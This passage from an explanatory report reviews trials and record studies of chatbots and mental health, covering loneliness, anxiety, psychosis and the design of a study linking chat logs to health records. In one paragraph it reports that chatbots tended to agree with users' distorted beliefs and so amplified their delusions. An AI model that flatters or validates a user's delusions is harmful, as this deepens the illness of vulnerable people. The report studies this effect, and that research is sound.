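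Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the explanation may have little to do with companionship. In 7.7% of written answers, people said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI. But participants knew which group they were in, and this could have influenced their answers about loneliness.

Two weeks after the trial, the groups' loneliness differed by 0.16 standard deviations. Only 66% of the control group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group, so dropout may have distorted the result. The two-week group also said they were still using AI less, but ChatGPT usage data showed no significant difference between the groups. Only 326 people shared those data, which exclude other assistants, so the discrepancy does not prove that people misreported their use.

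### Trials of chatbots built to help

Trials of chatbots designed for mental health test for benefits and often find them. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a therapy chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the Kai group scored about 2.1 points better than the waiting-list group on a 21-point anxiety scale. It also did better on depression, well-being and life satisfaction.

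More than half of the difference in anxiety arose because students on the waiting list got worse: their average score rose by 1.2 points, while the Kai group's fell by 0.9. Anxiety rose by about the same amount in group therapy, so stress outside the trial is a plausible explanation. If so, Kai may have protected students from that stress as well as relieving existing anxiety. Only 64% of students completed the survey three months later, which makes it harder to tell whether the benefit lasted.

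Other trials support only some of these benefits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines earlier trials and finds an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations in depression but almost none in anxiety, where Kai had its largest effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of an app called Flourish at several universities. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but more steeply among students with the app. The control group shows that Flourish accounted for only part of the decline among its users.

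These results do not show that general chatbots are safe for people with serious mental illness. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders, and clinicians reviewed conversations that Kai's software had flagged for acute distress.

### Where the methods agree and conflict

| Method | Main result | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's logs | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users | Whether users were ill, or what happened to them |
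| Danish records, described by Aarhus University | Possible harm in 38 of 53,974 psychiatric patients | How many cases staff missed, or whether chatbots caused those they recorded |
| Survey by Kirk and colleagues | A third of UK adults sought company or support from AI in a year | Whether it helped or harmed them |
| Trial by Fang and colleagues | Small differences between voice, text and topics | Whether people would do better without a chatbot |
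| Trial by Zhao and colleagues | Slightly less loneliness after two weeks without AI | Long-term effects and rare illness |
| Trial by Shoshani and colleagues | Less anxiety with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list | Effects of general chatbots, or on people with severe disorders |

Logs and health records agree most closely on how chatbots reinforce delusions. Sharma and colleagues found in Claude's logs that distorted beliefs usually began with the user and grew as the chatbot agreed. This fits the Vanderbilt raters' frequent choice of "amplifier". The two findings together make Sarma's third possibility more plausible, but they do not prove that the patients' illness would have been milder without AI.

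The trials are far too small to detect a rare illness, so the lack of a large average effect in them is consistent with the severe cases seen in clinics. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial observed its participants for a combined total of about 156 years. If 30 in 100,000 people develop psychosis in a year, one would expect 0.05 cases in the trial, or 0.09 if the chatbot doubled the risk. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, a trial would need about 80,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly concludes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups but have not measured how much of it chatbots cause across the population.

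Another disagreement between studies arises partly from how they defined their outcomes. Fang and colleagues linked personal topics to less emotional dependence, which they measured mainly as distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. The comparison groups also differed, with conversations on any topic in the first study and on politics in the second.

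The findings on loneliness conflict mainly because the trials studied different people and products. Students may benefit from an app built to improve well-being, while people who already use ChatGPT every day may benefit from a break. Heavier users in the OpenAI and MIT trial became lonelier, but in the Kai trial greater use went with larger reductions in anxiety. Nobody assigned the amount of use in either trial, so lonely people may seek out ChatGPT, and students may keep using a therapy chatbot because it helps.

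In Zhao and colleagues' trial, stopping ChatGPT use reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, while the amount of daily use made no difference. This could mean that some effects build up over years, which a four-week trial would miss. But people who adopted ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways.

### Linking conversations to health records

A study that combined chat logs with health records could follow enough people to detect rare illness. UCSF and Stanford planned to start a first version in 2026, comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis. The logs could also fill gaps in the notes. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may mention that they use a chatbot but not what they tell it.

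A study that includes only patients cannot show how often the same markers appear in people who stay well. Crises are rare, so most people with a marker might not be in crisis, just as most of a safety classifier's flags can be false. If so, a company that restricted access or alerted parents because of a marker would usually be wrong.

A larger study would therefore have to recruit users before anyone knew who would become ill. Participants would need to consent to share their health records and their conversations, ideally from every chatbot they use. An independent body could match the two sets of records and remove names before researchers saw them. The plan should cover what happens if someone withdraws or becomes too ill to decide about consent, and who must act if a researcher finds a current threat to life. If 1% of invited users agreed, recruiting 160,000 people would take 16 million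 invitations, and those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused.

Dates would show whether a change in chatbot use came before or after the first symptoms. But even perfect records would not solve the problem that people choose how much to chat. A provider could reduce this problem by giving a planned update to a random half of consenting users first, then comparing the health of the two halves. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, so that each chatbot could be compared with no chatbot. This design would also help on a larger scale.

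The study would have to count benefits as carefully as harms, including reduced loneliness, fewer symptoms and earlier treatment. It should therefore compare all psychiatric admissions, whether or not the notes mention a chatbot. Suppose that among 100,000 users, a chatbot causes 20 admissions in a year and prevents 30. Doctors might link some of the 20 to the chatbot, but the 30 prevented admissions would leave no record. Comparing total admissions would show the net fall of ten. Separate results for people with and without a history of psychosis could show whether the chatbot was helping one group while harming the other.
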